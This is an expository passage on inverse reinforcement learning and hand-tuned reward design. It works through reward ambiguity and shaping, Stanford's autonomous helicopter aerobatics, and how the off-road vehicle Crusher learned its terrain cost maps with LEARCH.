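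In each planning cycle, the planner generates about 4,000 candidate paths. The program finds the candidates closest to the path the human drove and adjusts the weights to make them more probable. The researchers trained separate weights for straight and curvy roads, starting once from random weights and once from weights that an expert had tuned by hand for general driving. They then measured how far the planner's chosen path was from the human's on other stretches of road:

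| Starting weights | Straight road | Curvy road |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73% closer after training | 43% closer |
| Tuned by an expert | 22% closer | 4% closer |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the learned weights outperform manually tuned ones. The evidence is fairly good on straight roads, but the 4% gain on curves is small, and the comparison favours learning somewhat because the expert had to find one set of weights for all roads. They also recorded the drives in static surroundings and switched off the detection of other road users. The results therefore show how smoothly and centrally the car drives along an empty street, but not how it would trade comfort against the risk of hitting a cyclist.

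The learned weights don't entirely determine that trade-off. The planner labels paths that lead to a collision, and its final path must satisfy constraints separate from the reward. This is safer than the simulator, where a collision was just another weighted feature in the reward. It also makes the weights easier to review, since a mistake in them should make the ride unpleasant before it makes it dangerous.

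The weights differed between straight and curvy roads. Rosbach and colleagues see this as an advantage because a simple weighted sum can then adapt to its surroundings, and they point out that an engineer can inspect the weights to see what each kind of road requires. But it also makes the weights hard to read as a description of what the driver values, since people presumably want much the same things before a bend and in it. If the weights have to change, the 12 features probably leave out something that matters to drivers, and the weights compensate for the omission differently on each kind of road.

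### Many rewards, one behaviour

Even with complete features and unlimited demonstrations, the weights would not be unique. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal. It therefore fits any behaviour the expert might show, but is useless to a planner. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated such degenerate solutions as a key difficulty and proposed choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. This rules out the zero reward but doesn't show that the expert had the chosen reward in mind.

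The weights are also ambiguous because multiplying all rewards by 10 or adding 5 to each step doesn't change the best policy. In the simulator, adding 5 to all five position weights has the same effect as adding 5 to each step, since exactly one of them applies at any time. The sign of a single lane weight is therefore meaningless by itself, and only the differences between position weights matter.

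Correlated features cause a similar problem. Suppose a driver always keeps to the right lane, and on every recorded road the right lane runs along a curb. A weight of 3 on the right lane and 0 on the curb explains his driving as well as 0 and 3, or 5 and −2. A program that penalizes large weights will produce 1.5 and 1.5. On a road with the curb on the other side, these four rewards value the lanes differently, and the demonstrations can't show which reward is correct.

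*Potential-based shaping* is harder to spot. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that one can choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward r for a step from state s to state s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole drive, the added terms cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The remainder depends only on where the drive began, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

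For example, suppose a driver earns 1 for each step that begins in the right lane and 0 for each step that begins in the middle lane. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 10 in the right lane and 0 in the middle:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle lane | 0 | 0 |
| Move from middle to right | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay in the right lane | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
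| Move from right to middle | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |

The original and shaped rewards both make the planner move to the right lane and stay there, but a reviewer would describe them differently. The original looks like a mild preference for the right lane, while the shaped one seems to assign no value to the lane itself and large values to lane changes. Comparing the two columns number by number would therefore suggest a large disagreement, so researchers have to remove such differences before measuring the distance between rewards.

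### When the road changes

Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour on the original road can lead to different behaviour when conditions change. Suppose a barrier is added between the lanes in the example, so that a car that steers right stays in the middle lane. Many programs store the reward as one number for each combination of state and action. The shaped reward then still contains the 9 calculated for steering right from the middle lane before the barrier was added, and the planner collects it at every step by steering into the barrier. The original reward gives nothing for this. The two rewards would lead to the same behaviour again if the program recomputed the shaping term from where the car actually ended up.

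Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains open. They assume a slightly random expert, as the maximum entropy method does, and perfect knowledge of how often he takes each action in each state. One can then choose any number v(s) for each state, and there is exactly one reward that fits the expert's behaviour and makes v(s) the total he can expect from that state onward:

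r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and λ measures how random his choices are. Choosing a different v changes the reward by a shaping term, so for this kind of expert, the rewards that fit his behavior differ only by shaping.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 1,000 states and five actions, the reward is 5,000 numbers. The five action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so observing them gives four independent facts per state, or 4,000 in total. One number per state therefore stays undetermined, however much behaviour is observed. A choice reflects both its immediate reward and the value of the states it leads to, and behaviour in one environment can't separate the two.

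Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two experts with the same reward determines that reward up to an added constant, if the experts have different discount factors or act under sufficiently different dynamics. In the lane example, a second driver with a discount factor of zero cares only about the current step. Under the original reward, he has no reason to leave the middle lane or to stay in it, so he moves right half the time. Under the stored shaped reward, with λ = 1, the odds that he moves right are e⁹ to 1, or about 8,100 to 1, so watching him for a minute would show which of the two rewards he has.

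"Sufficiently different" has a precise meaning, which *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses in terms of shaping. If shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same new reward, the two experts' behaviour cannot distinguish it from the original. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also analyses the case of three experts and the case of two who share an environment and differ only in their discount factors. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated behaviour cause large errors in the reward, so the reward may be identifiable in theory but not in practice.

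Some problems leave less room for ambiguity. A reward that depends only on the state, like the simulated car's, can't absorb most shaping terms, because these also depend on the action. Cao and colleagues show when a single expert is enough to determine such a reward. One expert isn't enough for a robot that must alternate between left and right steps. Adding 1 to the reward for left steps and subtracting 1/γ from the reward for right steps cancels out over each pair, so we can't tell from the robot's walk whether it prefers one foot. A known end to the task can also help, provided that the reward stays the same throughout and the machine can reach enough different states. The expert behaves differently as less time remains, and this change provides some of the information that a second discount factor would.

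These theorems assume ideal conditions. They require the expert's exact action probabilities in every state, but the "right lane nice" driver never entered the left lane in his two-minute demonstration. They also assume that the discount factor is known, but an engineer at Volkswagen set it by hand. Straight and curvy roads could in principle serve as the two different environments, but the method only works if one reward explains the driving in both. The theorem does not guarantee that such a reward exists, and the weights that Rosbach and colleagues found hint that there may be none with their 12 features.

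### Averaging over the candidates

An engineer who has only one set of demonstrations still has to give the planner an objective. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide the existing methods by how they handle this. Some use any reward that fits the demonstrations, though it may not be the right one. Others look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the rewards that fit, which can be overly cautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimize the average loss over all the rewards that fit.

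A policy's total reward is a sum, so its average total over many reward functions equals its total under the average reward function. The planner therefore needs only that average, which Lazzati and Metelli call the *reward centroid*. The average depends on which reward functions are included. Even drawing every reward uniformly between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others to be the expert's before anyone has seen the expert act, so Lazzati and Metelli choose a set of reward functions that gives every policy the same weight.

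For an expert who always takes the best action, the centroid gives 1 to the action he took in each state he visited and 0 to all others. The program can compute this from a list of what the expert did, without a planner. In states that don't occur in the recordings, the centroid gives every action the same value, which is 0.2 if there are five actions. For the slightly random expert, the centroid is the logarithm of the probability of each action, so an action he takes 90% of the time gets −0.11 and one he takes 10% of the time gets −2.30.

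Such a reward is easy to read, but it contains little more than the recording. Cao and colleagues had used a reward of the same kind, positive for the expert's action and zero for the rest, to illustrate how little behaviour reveals. In simulations, Lazzati and Metelli moved an expert's centroid to a ten-by-ten grid where the arrow actions worked in reverse, so that "left" moved right. In the squares the expert had visited, the planner tried to repeat his actions, much like a policy designed to imitate him. If the expert had gone right to reach something there, repeating his action would move the planner left, away from it.

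In the original environment, planning with the centroid is guaranteed to be optimal under the expert's true reward, as long as the assumptions about his behaviour hold. Where nothing else is known, repeating the expert may be as reasonable as any other guess. But the equal values for unvisited states would be a poor guide for a car. If a driver always stayed on the road, each step off it would earn 0.2, while an unusual manoeuvre on the road would earn 0. The middle lane driver's weights had the same flaw. His two minutes in one lane contained no evidence that the grass was worse than the lane beside his, so an engineer who knows that it is has to add that to the reward by hand.

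## Helicopter aerobatics: unsafe weights and a readable target path

Engineers who applied inverse reinforcement learning to real helicopters also had to supply much of the objective by hand. A bad set of weights wastes a little computing time in the driving simulator, but it can destroy a real helicopter. The work took place over several years at Stanford University, whose project page dates the first autonomous flips, rolls and funnels to November 2006, the tic-toc to September 2007 and the first full airshow to November 2007. During that year, the researchers switched from inferring reward weights to inferring the path the pilot was trying to fly.

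### A reward made of squared errors

The helicopters were competition models about 135 cm long and about 5 kg in weight. Each had four controls. Two tilted it forward or back and left or right, one turned it about its vertical axis, and the collective set the thrust of the main rotor. These controls aren't enough to correct position and orientation independently. To move left, for example, a helicopter has to lean left. A controller must therefore allow some error in one quantity to reduce the error in another, and the reward determines how much.

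Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, used a reward with 24 features for the 2006 flights. Each feature is a squared quantity that counts as a penalty:

R = −(w₁e₁² + w₂e₂² + … + w₂₄e₂₄²).

Twelve of the quantities are differences from a target path, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Another eight are the four control inputs and their changes since the previous time step. The rest are errors accumulated over time. Because the quantities are squared, an error of 2 metres is penalised four times as heavily as an error of 1 metre.

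Squaring the errors also makes the best controller easy to compute. If the dynamics were linear, a standard method called the linear quadratic regulator would find it directly, as a list of numbers to multiply the current errors by. A helicopter's dynamics are far from linear, so the program approximates them as linear around a predicted flight, finds the best controller for that approximation, predicts the flight again with that controller, and repeats. The resulting controller is reliable only near the predicted flight.

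The penalty on changes in input was added because, without it, the controllers switched rapidly between low and high values on the real helicopter and flew badly. A penalty on the size of the inputs alone can't prevent this. If the collective alternates between −0.5 and 0.5, its square is 0.25 at every step, the same as if it stayed at 0.5. The squared change is 1 at every step when the collective alternates and 0 when it stays constant, so a penalty on changes distinguishes the two.

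However, flips and rolls need some fast changes in the inputs, so the program first planned the whole sequence of inputs for a flight without disturbances. It then designed the controller with a penalty only on changes that departed from this plan.

### Weights too dangerous to fly

To find the trade-offs between the 24 features, Abbeel and colleagues recorded a pilot's flight and used the algorithm that Abbeel and Ng had applied to the simulated car. But the intermediate weights it produced were often unsafe to fly.

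The researchers don't describe what was wrong with these weights. In the earlier example with two driving features, the algorithm briefly penalized the lane where the expert spent most of his time, and something similar may have happened here. This does no harm if the algorithm only has to find one good policy, or a good average, by the end, but a helicopter has to survive every test flight.

The team therefore still compared the helicopter with the pilot, but adjusted by hand the weights of the features on which the two differed most. Suppose the pilot's squared changes in input add up to 2 over a manoeuvre and the helicopter's to 9, while their squared position errors are 40 and 38. The engineer would raise the penalty on input changes and leave the position weight alone. The maximum entropy method adjusts weights in the same direction, but it adjusts all of them at once, by amounts that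 a formula determines. An engineer can make one modest change and refuse any that looks dangerous.

The manual procedure converged after a few rounds. Abbeel and colleagues did not compare it with tuning by an engineer who had no recording of the pilot, so it is unclear how much the recording helped.

### The flip and the funnel

In a forward flip, the helicopter rotates through 360 degrees, ideally in place. A quarter of the way through, it points straight down and falls, because the rotor can only push along its own axis, which is then horizontal. Once upside down, it has to reverse its thrust to regain the lost height while it continues to rotate.

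The researchers chose the flip's weights by hand and spent about an hour getting a controller that could flip indefinitely in their simulator. On the real helicopter, this controller oscillated, unlike the pilot's flips. The researchers therefore raised the penalty on changes in input, which gave them their final controller. They used the same weights for the roll.

The simulator had not predicted the oscillation, so it must have differed from the real helicopter in some relevant way. Delay may have contributed, because a controller that reacts to slightly old information tends to overcorrect. In other simulator tests, performance was affected most by the delay from a filter on the sensor readings and by noise in the estimated state. A higher penalty on changes makes the controller gentle enough to tolerate the simulator's inaccuracy, but doesn't correct it. The final weight may therefore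 partly compensate for flaws in the simulator, so it isn't a clean measure of how much the pilot dislikes abrupt movements.

In a tail-in funnel, the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its tail toward the centre, pitched steeply so that the rotor's thrust holds it in the turn. Abbeel and colleagues flew one for 80 seconds at 5.3 metres per second around a circle of 5-metre radius, which requires a pitch of about 30 degrees. Over twelve circuits, the typical (root mean square) error was 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading. They report that expert pilots can maintain this accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

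The funnels depended on a penalty for accumulated heading error. A controller that responds only to the current error can leave a steady error, for example when a constant wind balances its correction. The researchers therefore added up the past orientation errors, multiplying each by 0.99 for every time step since it occurred. An error that stays at 5 degrees eventually gives a sum of 500, while errors that alternate between 5 degrees left and right nearly cancel.

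Without the accumulated heading error in the reward, the heading was off by 20 to 40 degrees and the controllers often failed entirely. The linear approximation of the dynamics is accurate near the predicted flight. An error of that size takes the helicopter away from that flight, so the controller's inputs suit the situation less well and the error grows. Adding accumulated position errors brought no benefit, and when the researchers gave them a larger weight, the controllers often became unstable. An engineer would have trouble predicting from the list of features alone that the heading penalty was essential and the position penalty harmful.

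### Inferring the path the pilot meant to fly

All of these penalties refer to a target path, which the researchers wrote by hand in 2006. For the flips and rolls, this path was so far from anything the helicopter could fly that the program at first failed to find a controller. The team had to start the program on an artificial model in which the helicopter follows the path almost automatically, then gradually change this model into the real one. This worked for flips and rolls, which the helicopter then flew at the level of a novice, but never for the tic-toc.

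Replaying the pilot's control movements was not an alternative. A slight breeze or the amount of fuel in the tank is enough to make each flight different, according to *Self-flying Stanford robocopter learn tricks though observation* (2008), a newspaper report on the project. Training a policy to copy the pilot's choices has a similar weakness. *The Ultimate Pilot Program*, a commentary on the Stanford work, reports that policies copied from pilots of a small plane failed badly whenever a disturbance put the plane in a situation that was not in the training data.

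From 2007 the team inferred the target path from several demonstrations instead. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers picked the flights that were reasonably good, typically about five. They described each one as a copy of the hidden, intended path with two kinds of error:

recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + drift + noise.

To allow for differences in pace, Coates and colleagues gave the hidden path twice as many time steps as the average recording. Each new entry in a recording corresponds to a point one, two or three steps further along the path. Two steps means the pilot is flying at the average pace, one means slower, and three means faster.

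The program begins by spacing each recording evenly along the hidden path. Holding this timing fixed, it estimates the path that best fits the recordings and the helicopter's dynamics. It then looks for the timing that best matches each recording to that path, using a method from speech recognition that aligns fast and slow pronunciations of the same word, and repeats these two steps. The dynamics model can be crude because the program also estimates corrections for errors that recur in all the flights. In the first 40 seconds of one airshow, these errors in vertical acceleration were roughly 1 to 2g, and their exact size and location only became clear once the recordings were aligned.

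The drift term lets the whole recording wander slowly relative to the hidden path, because even an expert has trouble staying over one spot during aerobatics. Ordinary noise describes this error poorly. If the helicopter spends five seconds 2 metres too far east, a log with 100 entries a second contains 500 readings that agree with each other, and under ordinary noise they would count as strong evidence that the pilot wanted to be there. The researchers applied the drift term only to position.

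The method cannot remove every error, because it relies on the pilot making different mistakes on different flights. If he tilts too far at the same point every time, the inferred path will contain the same tilt.

### Advice as a soft constraint

Engineers can also tell the program what they know about a manoeuvre. For flips, rolls and tic-tocs, Coates and colleagues added the advice that the helicopter should stay in one place. For the airshow, they specified that loops should lie in a single vertical plane and hurricanes (fast backward funnels) in a horizontal one.

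The program treats each piece of advice as one more noisy measurement of the hidden path. Suppose the recordings put the helicopter 2 metres east of its starting point at some moment in a flip, with a variance of 1 m², while the advice puts it at 0 with a variance of 0.25 m². If we ignore the drift and the dynamics, the best estimate weights each value by the inverse of its variance:

(2/1 + 0/0.25) / (1/1 + 1/0.25) = 2/5 = 0.4 metres.

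If the advice had a variance of 4 m², the estimate would be 1.6 metres. A strict rule would force the estimate to 0, but no helicopter can flip without changing position. The variance lets the program follow the advice as far as the physics and the recordings allow.

Plots of the inferred path show whether the advice worked. Seen from above, the airshow's loops lay close to one vertical plane. They were also rounder, although nobody had told the program that loops should be round. An engineer or pilot can check such a plot against their own idea of the manoeuvre without knowing anything about the algorithm.

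### Why the weights stopped mattering so much

The new reward penalizes departures from the inferred path, its control inputs and the planned changes in those inputs. The engineers still chose the weights, but they didn't need to choose them precisely, probably because the helicopter could very nearly fly the inferred path, as Abbeel and colleagues suggested in 2010.

An invented example shows why this would matter. Suppose a hand-written path specifies a position and a pitch angle that the helicopter can't have at the same time. If it holds the position exactly, its pitch is off by 20 degrees, and each metre of position error reduces the pitch error by 10 degrees. With weights of 1 per square metre and 0.01 per square degree, the penalty is lowest at errors of 1 metre and 10 degrees. If the engineer raises the position weight to 9, the optimum moves to 0.2 metres and 18 degrees. The weights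 thus determine how the error is split between position and pitch, and a bad choice may leave the helicopter at a dangerous angle.

If the helicopter can fly the path exactly, doing so makes both errors zero. The total penalty is then zero whatever the weights, and no other flight can do better. The weights still determine how the helicopter returns to the path after a gust of wind, but they no longer shape the manoeuvre itself.

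### Results in the air

On its first autonomous attempt at a full airshow, the helicopter had a typical position error of 3.29 metres. After the team added data from autonomous flights to the dynamics model, the error fell to 1.75 metres, a little more than the length of the helicopter. The team could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. Garett Oku, the pilot who gave the demonstrations, agreed that the controller flew better than he had.

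Coates and colleagues compared the new controller with the one from 2006 on in-place rolls. The helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres with the new controller and 4.6 metres with the old one. This improvement can't be attributed to the inferred path alone, because the new system also used separate dynamics models for each part of the manoeuvre and recomputed its controls 20 times a second, looking two seconds ahead. The tic-toc's success on the first attempt is better evidence for the inferred path, because the researchers had tried extensively to write one by hand. But they made those attempts with the older controller, so the path wasn't the only difference there either.

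A target path also covers only the manoeuvre the pilot demonstrated. For longer missions, Abbeel and colleagues suggested building a library of short manoeuvres that a planner could combine in sequence. *Parameterized maneuver learning for autonomous helicopter flight* (2010) instead used several demonstrations to learn adjustable versions of a manoeuvre rather than one fixed path.

### Landing without an engine, and chaos

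The pilot's own path was not always the best one for the helicopter. When a helicopter's engine fails, a skilled pilot can still land by autorotation, in which air flowing up through the blades keeps the rotor turning as the helicopter descends. Near the ground, the pilot flares, pitching the helicopter back to slow it down, and uses the energy left in the rotor to land softly.

Abbeel and colleagues divided the manoeuvre into three phases. For the glide, they set fixed targets based on typical values from the pilot's flights: 8 metres per second forward, 5 metres per second down and a rotor speed of 1,150 revolutions per minute. The flare began 9 metres above the ground. Its target was the pilot's best demonstration, slowed down so that it ended with no forward speed. At half a metre, the helicopter switched to the last phase, in which it stayed level and sank gently as the rotor lost speed.

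They slowed the flare because the pilot and the computer perceive different things. The pilot is better at judging the distance to the ground, so he can approach fast and convert his speed into rotor speed at the right moment. The computer measures rotor speed more accurately and can maintain it during the descent, so it needs less forward speed. An exact copy of the pilot's path would have been optimized for his eyes. With the slower path, the helicopter made 25 autorotation landings without any damage. (The engine was idling and disconnected from the rotor, not switched off.)

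In the manoeuvre called chaos, the helicopter flips repeatedly in place while spinning about its own vertical axis, typically at more than 300 degrees per second. The spin made the dynamics too nonlinear and unpredictable for the usual method. The researchers therefore removed it from the dynamics model and the cost function, so the controller only had to steer the plane of the rotor and could ignore where the nose pointed. The target path came from demonstrations of ordinary flips, so the pilot never had to demonstrate chaos itself. The researchers then set the spin rate by hand to 320 degrees per second.

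At this rate the helicopter turns 16 degrees between two control updates, so an input that starts in the right direction soon points in the wrong one. The controller compensates by turning each command back by half that angle, or 8 degrees. Pilots consider a chaos good if the orientation changes smoothly but never seems to repeat. The objective rewards only flips and a constant spin, and the researchers relied on the combination to look right.

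### What the team learned and what it set by hand

| Part of the system | 2006 flips and rolls | Aerobatics from 2007 | Autorotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target path | Written by hand | Inferred from about five chosen flights, plus advice | Best flare slowed by hand; fixed targets for glide and landing |
| Choice of penalties | By hand | By hand | By hand |
| Weights | By hand, guided by comparison with the pilot | By hand, with many settings working | By hand |
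| Dynamics model | Form chosen by hand, numbers fitted to flight data | Same, with local corrections | Same, with rotor speed added |

No column contains reward weights that came directly from an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, though some descriptions of the project suggest otherwise. *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, an overview by the same group, lists reward parameters among the things that demonstrations help to learn, and *The Ultimate Pilot Program* describes the size of the penalties as implicit in the pilot's behaviour. This is true in that the pilot's flights guided the engineers' choices. But the only part of the objective that a program inferred was the path, and it used flights the engineers selected and advice they supplied.

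### How the team found and repaired faults

The researchers tested every controller in simulation before they flew it. In 2006 the simulator included sensor noise and the same filters the helicopter used. The first dynamics model was good enough for the flips and rolls, but the funnels needed two rounds of test flights and refitting. Simulation later became less informative. Once the team had fitted dynamics models to each stretch of the target path, simulated flights were nearly perfect, but the helicopter was still off by more than 3 metres in the first real airshow. Simulation also can't show that the target path is wrong, because it only tests how well the controller follows that path.

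During a real flight, the computer's commands reached the helicopter only while the safety pilot held down a switch on his transmitter. If he let go, his own controls took over at once. The computer also added an offset to one of its signals, too small to affect the flight, so that the researchers could tell from the recorded commands whether the pilot or the computer had been flying.

After an unsatisfactory flight, the team corrected only the dynamics model and kept the old path, partly to save time. Updating the model and computing a new controller took seconds, but inferring the path again took several minutes, and a tank of fuel lasted only about eight minutes. However, under the corrected model, the helicopter might no longer be able to fly the old path exactly, and that ability was why the choice of weights had mattered so little.

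Abbeel and colleagues also tried to interpret the controller's 17-by-17 tables of numbers. The program computes one table for each moment of the flight to estimate how much future penalty each combination of current errors will cause. Six combinations accounted for about 97% of the total in most of these tables, but none of the most important combinations stayed dominant throughout the flight. The researchers offered no formal guarantee that the controller was robust, relying instead on extensive simulation and many successful flights.

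Some failures had nothing to do with the objective. *Self-flying Stanford robocopter learn tricks though observation* describes a day in 2008 when shifting clouds caused the tracking camera to lose the helicopter, so the computer no longer had the helicopter's position. An alarm sounded, and the researchers took over the controls and landed it safely.

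## Off-road driving: cost maps and faulty demonstrations

A loop has the same shape wherever a helicopter flies it, so the Stanford team could infer one target path and reuse it. An off-road vehicle crosses different ground on every trip, so it needs a cost function that also works on terrain no expert has driven over. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz learned such functions for Crusher, a six-wheeled robotic vehicle that can cross steep slopes, ditches, large boulders and dense vegetation (*Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, 2010). Crusher had to drive safely and as quickly as possible between waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometres apart (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, *Learning for Autonomous Navigation*, 2010).

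### From terrain to a cost map

Crusher's perception system divides the ground into small squares and measures features of each one, such as the height of the tallest object and the density of objects at wheel level. The cost function turns each square's features into a positive number, and the planner searches the resulting cost map for the path with the lowest total cost.

Early off-road robots only distinguished passable squares from impassable ones. This is too crude for natural terrain, where a vehicle can cross many bushes, slopes and shallow ditches but should avoid some of them if the detour is short. The cost function must determine how far Crusher should drive through dense vegetation to avoid a small ditch. If a metre of vegetation costs 3 more than a metre of open ground and crossing the ditch adds 30, the planner will route Crusher through up to 10 metres of vegetation. On open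 ground with a few obvious obstacles, almost any cost function leads to the same path, so a successful drive there is little evidence that the costs are right.

Crusher uses two cost maps. Engineers prepare one before the drive from satellite images and aerial laser measurements, which may cover hundreds of square kilometres. The vehicle computes the other as it drives, using its cameras and laser scanners. This map is detailed up to 20 metres away and coarser from there to 60 metres. The software merges the two, so the planner always has a path to the goal. Crusher also learns to estimate costs at long range from the costs it computes at short range, so a mistake in the short-range cost function also affects the distant part of the map.

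### Reading the map and finding the fault

A cost map is easy to display as a picture in which brighter squares have higher costs. An engineer can put it next to a satellite image, check that roads are dark and trees are bright, and draw the planned path on top. This works even if the function that produced the costs is too complicated to read.

The picture can still be misleading, as in the maximum margin planning experiments, where a map that looked right led to poor paths. The planner may also use the costs differently from how they appear on the map. Crusher's long-range planner allows for the size of the vehicle by averaging the costs around each square. Suppose one square costs 100 and its eight neighbours cost 1 each. The average over the nine squares is 12, which the planner might accept to avoid a long detour. Another planner, given the same map, might use the highest of the nine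 costs, which is 100, and go around.

When a robot drives over something it should have avoided, or avoids something harmless, the fault may lie in perception, in planning or in the cost function that connects them. Silver and colleagues point out that hand-tuned costs make it hard to tell which. Engineers stop tuning when more effort no longer seems worthwhile, so they don't know whether better costs would have prevented the failure.

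The recorded outputs of the components can still help identify which one failed. Suppose Crusher drives into a ditch. If the recorded features describe flat ground, perception missed the ditch or has no feature for it. If the features record the drop but the ditch's square has a low cost, the cost function is wrong. If the square has a high cost and a lower-cost path was available, the planner is at fault. Less obviously, the ditch may have had a high cost while every way around it had an even higher one. In that case the planner worked correctly and no single square looks wrong, but the costs are wrong relative to one another.

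Testing each component by itself doesn't necessarily show how much its errors matter. To simplify the problem, many engineers first train a classifier to sort terrain into classes such as grass, bush and rock, then choose a cost for each class. Silver and colleagues note that frequent confusion between two kinds of harmless bush may have almost no effect on the driving, while occasionally mistaking a rock for a bush can cause a crash. A classifier that makes fewer errors overall may therefore be more dangerous if its errors are of the second kind.

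### How LEARCH changes the costs

The team learned Crusher's cost functions with LEARCH (short for "learning to search"), the non-linear extension of maximum margin planning. For the satellite map, an expert draws good paths on the image. For the onboard map, a safety operator drives Crusher by remote control while it records its sensor data. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Give every square a cost of 1.
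2. Use the planner to find the cheapest path between the endpoints of each demonstration.
3. Count how often the planner's path and the expert's path visit each combination of features.
4. Mark the combinations that the planner visits more often for a higher cost, and those that the expert visits more often for a lower one.
5. Fit a simple function R of the features that is positive where costs should rise and negative where they should fall.
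6. Multiply each cost by exp(ηR), where η is a small step size, and go back to step 2.

Suppose again that an expert follows a road for ten squares instead of taking a six-square shortcut over grass. Every square costs 1 at first, so the planner takes the shortcut. If R is 1 for grass and −1 for road, and η is 0.5, the first update raises the cost of grass to about 1.65 and lowers the cost of road to 0.61. The shortcut now costs 9.9 and the road 6.1, so the planner would follow the road. During training, however, LEARCH subtracts a loss of 1 from each square away from the expert's path. This lowers the cost of the shortcut to 3.9, so LEARCH makes another update. Grass then costs 2.72 and road 0.37. Even after the subtraction, the shortcut costs 10.3 and the road 3.7, so the updates stop.

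Fitting R in step 5 lets the algorithm generalise to new ground. If it only changed the cost of each exact combination of features it had seen, it would learn nothing about grass of a slightly different colour. The multiplication in step 6 keeps all costs positive, which many planners require, and lets them differ by large factors. In one test, Ratliff and colleagues used only blurred versions of a greyscale satellite image as features. Ordinary maximum margin planning produced costs so similar that the planned path ran almost straight to the goal. The exponential version reproduced the expert's behaviour on unseen ground after six rounds of updates.

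Some earlier systems treated the ground a driver had crossed as good and the ground next to it as bad. But a driver crossing an open field has no objection to the grass on either side of his track. LEARCH raises the cost of that grass only if the planner's lowest-cost path crosses it instead of following the driver's track. It lowers costs along his track only until that track becomes the lowest-cost path, so he can ford a stream to reach a bridge without the planner learning a low cost for streams in general.

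The function R can be anything from a weighted sum to a neural network. For satellite maps, Ratliff and colleagues got the best results from weighted sums with a few added features learned with simple decision trees. More flexible functions fitted the training paths better but often did worse on new ones. The researchers note that engineers tend to hand-write cost functions in much the same form, mostly a weighted sum with a few special cases. This form is also easier to review, since an engineer can examine the few learned features one at a time.

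In the onboard version, the map changes as the vehicle moves, so the program divides each recorded drive into time steps and treats each step as a separate demonstration of where to go, given what the sensors had detected by then. About 3 kilometres of driving produced hundreds of thousands of examples of squares to cross and millions of examples of squares to avoid. These examples provide less evidence than their number suggests, because successive steps contain mostly the same ground and the same decisions.

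### Detours that no cost function can explain

LEARCH assumes that some cost function would make the demonstrated path the lowest-cost one. This is often not true of paths that people choose. Suppose an expert drives around an obstacle on uniform grass and keeps well away from it, using 120 squares where the planner uses 100. The planner's path has a lower total cost for any positive cost of grass. Because the expert's path crosses 20 more squares of grass, LEARCH lowers the cost of grass. The planner's path still has the lower total cost, so LEARCH lowers the cost of grass again in the next round.

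A wide detour of this kind can also keep the planner from matching other demonstrations. In an example from the Crusher work, one lowered the cost of grass so far that the planner no longer reproduced a second path, which it could otherwise have matched. Silver and colleagues corrected this with *balanced weighting*, which gives visits on the planner's and expert's paths the same total influence. In the invented case, each of the planner's 100 visits counts for 1/100 and each of the expert's 120 visits for 1/120. Both sets add up to 1, so they cancel and the cost of grass doesn't change. In the Crusher example, balanced weighting raised the cost of grass by about 12%, and the planner matched the second path.

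The researchers tested this on paths that a planner generated from a known cost function and on paths that experts drew by hand. Balanced and ordinary weighting performed about equally well on the planner's paths, but balanced weighting was clearly better on the hand-drawn ones. This contrast supports their explanation, because the planner's paths contain no unnecessary detours.

Balanced weighting keeps an unexplained detour from distorting the other costs, but if the expert had a good reason for staying far from the obstacle, such as loose rock around its base, the planner still won't account for it. An engineer would have to add a feature that records the rock or the distance to the nearest obstacle.

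### Small wobbles

Experts also make errors too small to notice. In another of the paper's examples, two demonstrated paths pass slightly too close to some trees. This prevents LEARCH from raising the cost of trees enough, so the planner fails to reproduce one of the two paths.

Silver and colleagues deal with this by treating a demonstration as a corridor. In every round, the program finds the lowest-cost path within a set distance of the expert's and uses it in place of the original. The two paths by the trees can then move aside a little. This change tripled the cost of the trees on average, which was enough for the planner to match the path it had missed.

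On the satellite data, narrow corridors brought the planner's paths closer to new expert paths, but corridors that were too wide gave no benefit. The pattern was the same on the onboard data, though the differences were small. A wide corridor can erase a deliberate choice by the expert, such as passing to the left of a hole instead of driving through it.

The method is also somewhat circular, because the program uses its current cost function to correct the demonstrations from which it learns that function. With a single demonstration, it can settle on poor costs that the corrected demonstration then seems to support. The researchers found that this was no longer a problem in practice once they used several demonstrations.

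### Moments that contradict the rest of the drive

Some parts of a recording are misleading even though the driver made no mistake. In one of Crusher's drives, the operator apparently meant to continue straight ahead until he saw a dead end. The recording contains the path he drove, not the one he was planning, so just before he noticed the dead end, it pairs sensor data showing open ground with a path that turns away from it. If the program learned from that moment, it would wrongly learn to avoid the open ground.

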